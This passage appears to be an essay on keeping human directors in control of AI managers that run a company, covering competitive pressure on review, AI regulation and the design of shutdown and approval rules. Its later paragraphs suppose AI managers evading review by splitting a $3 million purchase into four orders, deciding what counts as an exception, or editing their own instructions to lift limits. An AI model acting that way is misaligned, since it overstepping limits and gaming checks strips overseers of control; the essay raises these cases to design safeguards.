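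Competition puts the most pressure on human review of frequent decisions. Directors who take a week to settle a price that a rival sets in a second will lose business. A week spent on a change of goals that will last ten years is only about 0.2% of that time, so a company can reserve such changes for its directors with almost no disadvantage, whatever its rivals do. Requiring human approval for every change to the AI is much harder when rivals don't, and a rule that binds all competitors would help most there.

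Such rules are hard to keep because states and countries compete too. Newsom vetoed an earlier version of the California law in 2025, calling its restrictions "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The state's Chamber of Commerce had been campaigning against AI rules that it thought would make California less competitive. The version he signed no longer covers hiring, promotion or independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Competitiveness was also a stated aim of the European package that delayed Article 14, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most*, although the law's stated reasons for the delay are late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Raposo thinks the act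 demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the EU merely bought time (2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*).

The White House accord avoids this pressure because it is not binding. But its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Codifying them would at least stop an American company from gaining an advantage by skipping them.

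Good evidence supports the objection about skill. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Adding a person tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. So a director who overrules a capable AI on the price of spare parts will probably make things worse.

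But those experiments had right answers. Whether a company should accept less profit in order to serve rural hospitals depends on what its owners want, and an AI can't be better than the owners at deciding that. People should therefore set the company's goals and let AI managers make most of the decisions about how to reach them. This also leaves people with fewer decisions to make. The directors could replace thousands of reviews with one rule, that no hospital waits more than three days for a repair without their consent, and judge only the exceptions. If 0.1% of the 10,000 daily decisions were exceptions, a full-time reviewer could spend ten minutes on each and finish in less than two hours. If 1% were, there would be 100 a day, and the reviewer would soon be approving them unread.

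A board that meets four times a year would need a human executive to handle even ten exceptions a day. The executive would have to hear about them from the hospitals as well as from the AI managers, who might otherwise decide what counts as an exception. If the board reviews only purchases above $1 million, an AI manager could also avoid review by splitting a $3 million equipment purchase into four orders. The limit should therefore apply to the company's total spending in a year with one supplier or on one project.

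A company's rules can easily reserve the shutdown decision for its human directors. To use that power in practice, the directors need a way to stop the AI without going through the AI managers, and enough trained staff to keep urgent repairs going afterwards. They would also be more willing to use it if they could stop just one region or one type of work, since stopping everything might bankrupt the company.

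Changes to the AI are the hardest decisions to reserve, because they are frequent, technical and easy to describe as routine maintenance. Directors can't read the code, but they could require outside specialists to test any change to the AI managers' goals, permissions or reporting duties, and let smaller updates through as long as staff can reverse them. Two people working separately could approve the larger changes, as Article 14 requires for face identification. Specialists would slow the company down, but delay is more worth accepting here than anywhere else, because an AI manager that could change its own instructions could also remove the three-day rule, raise the spending limit or shorten the list of decisions it must bring to the board.
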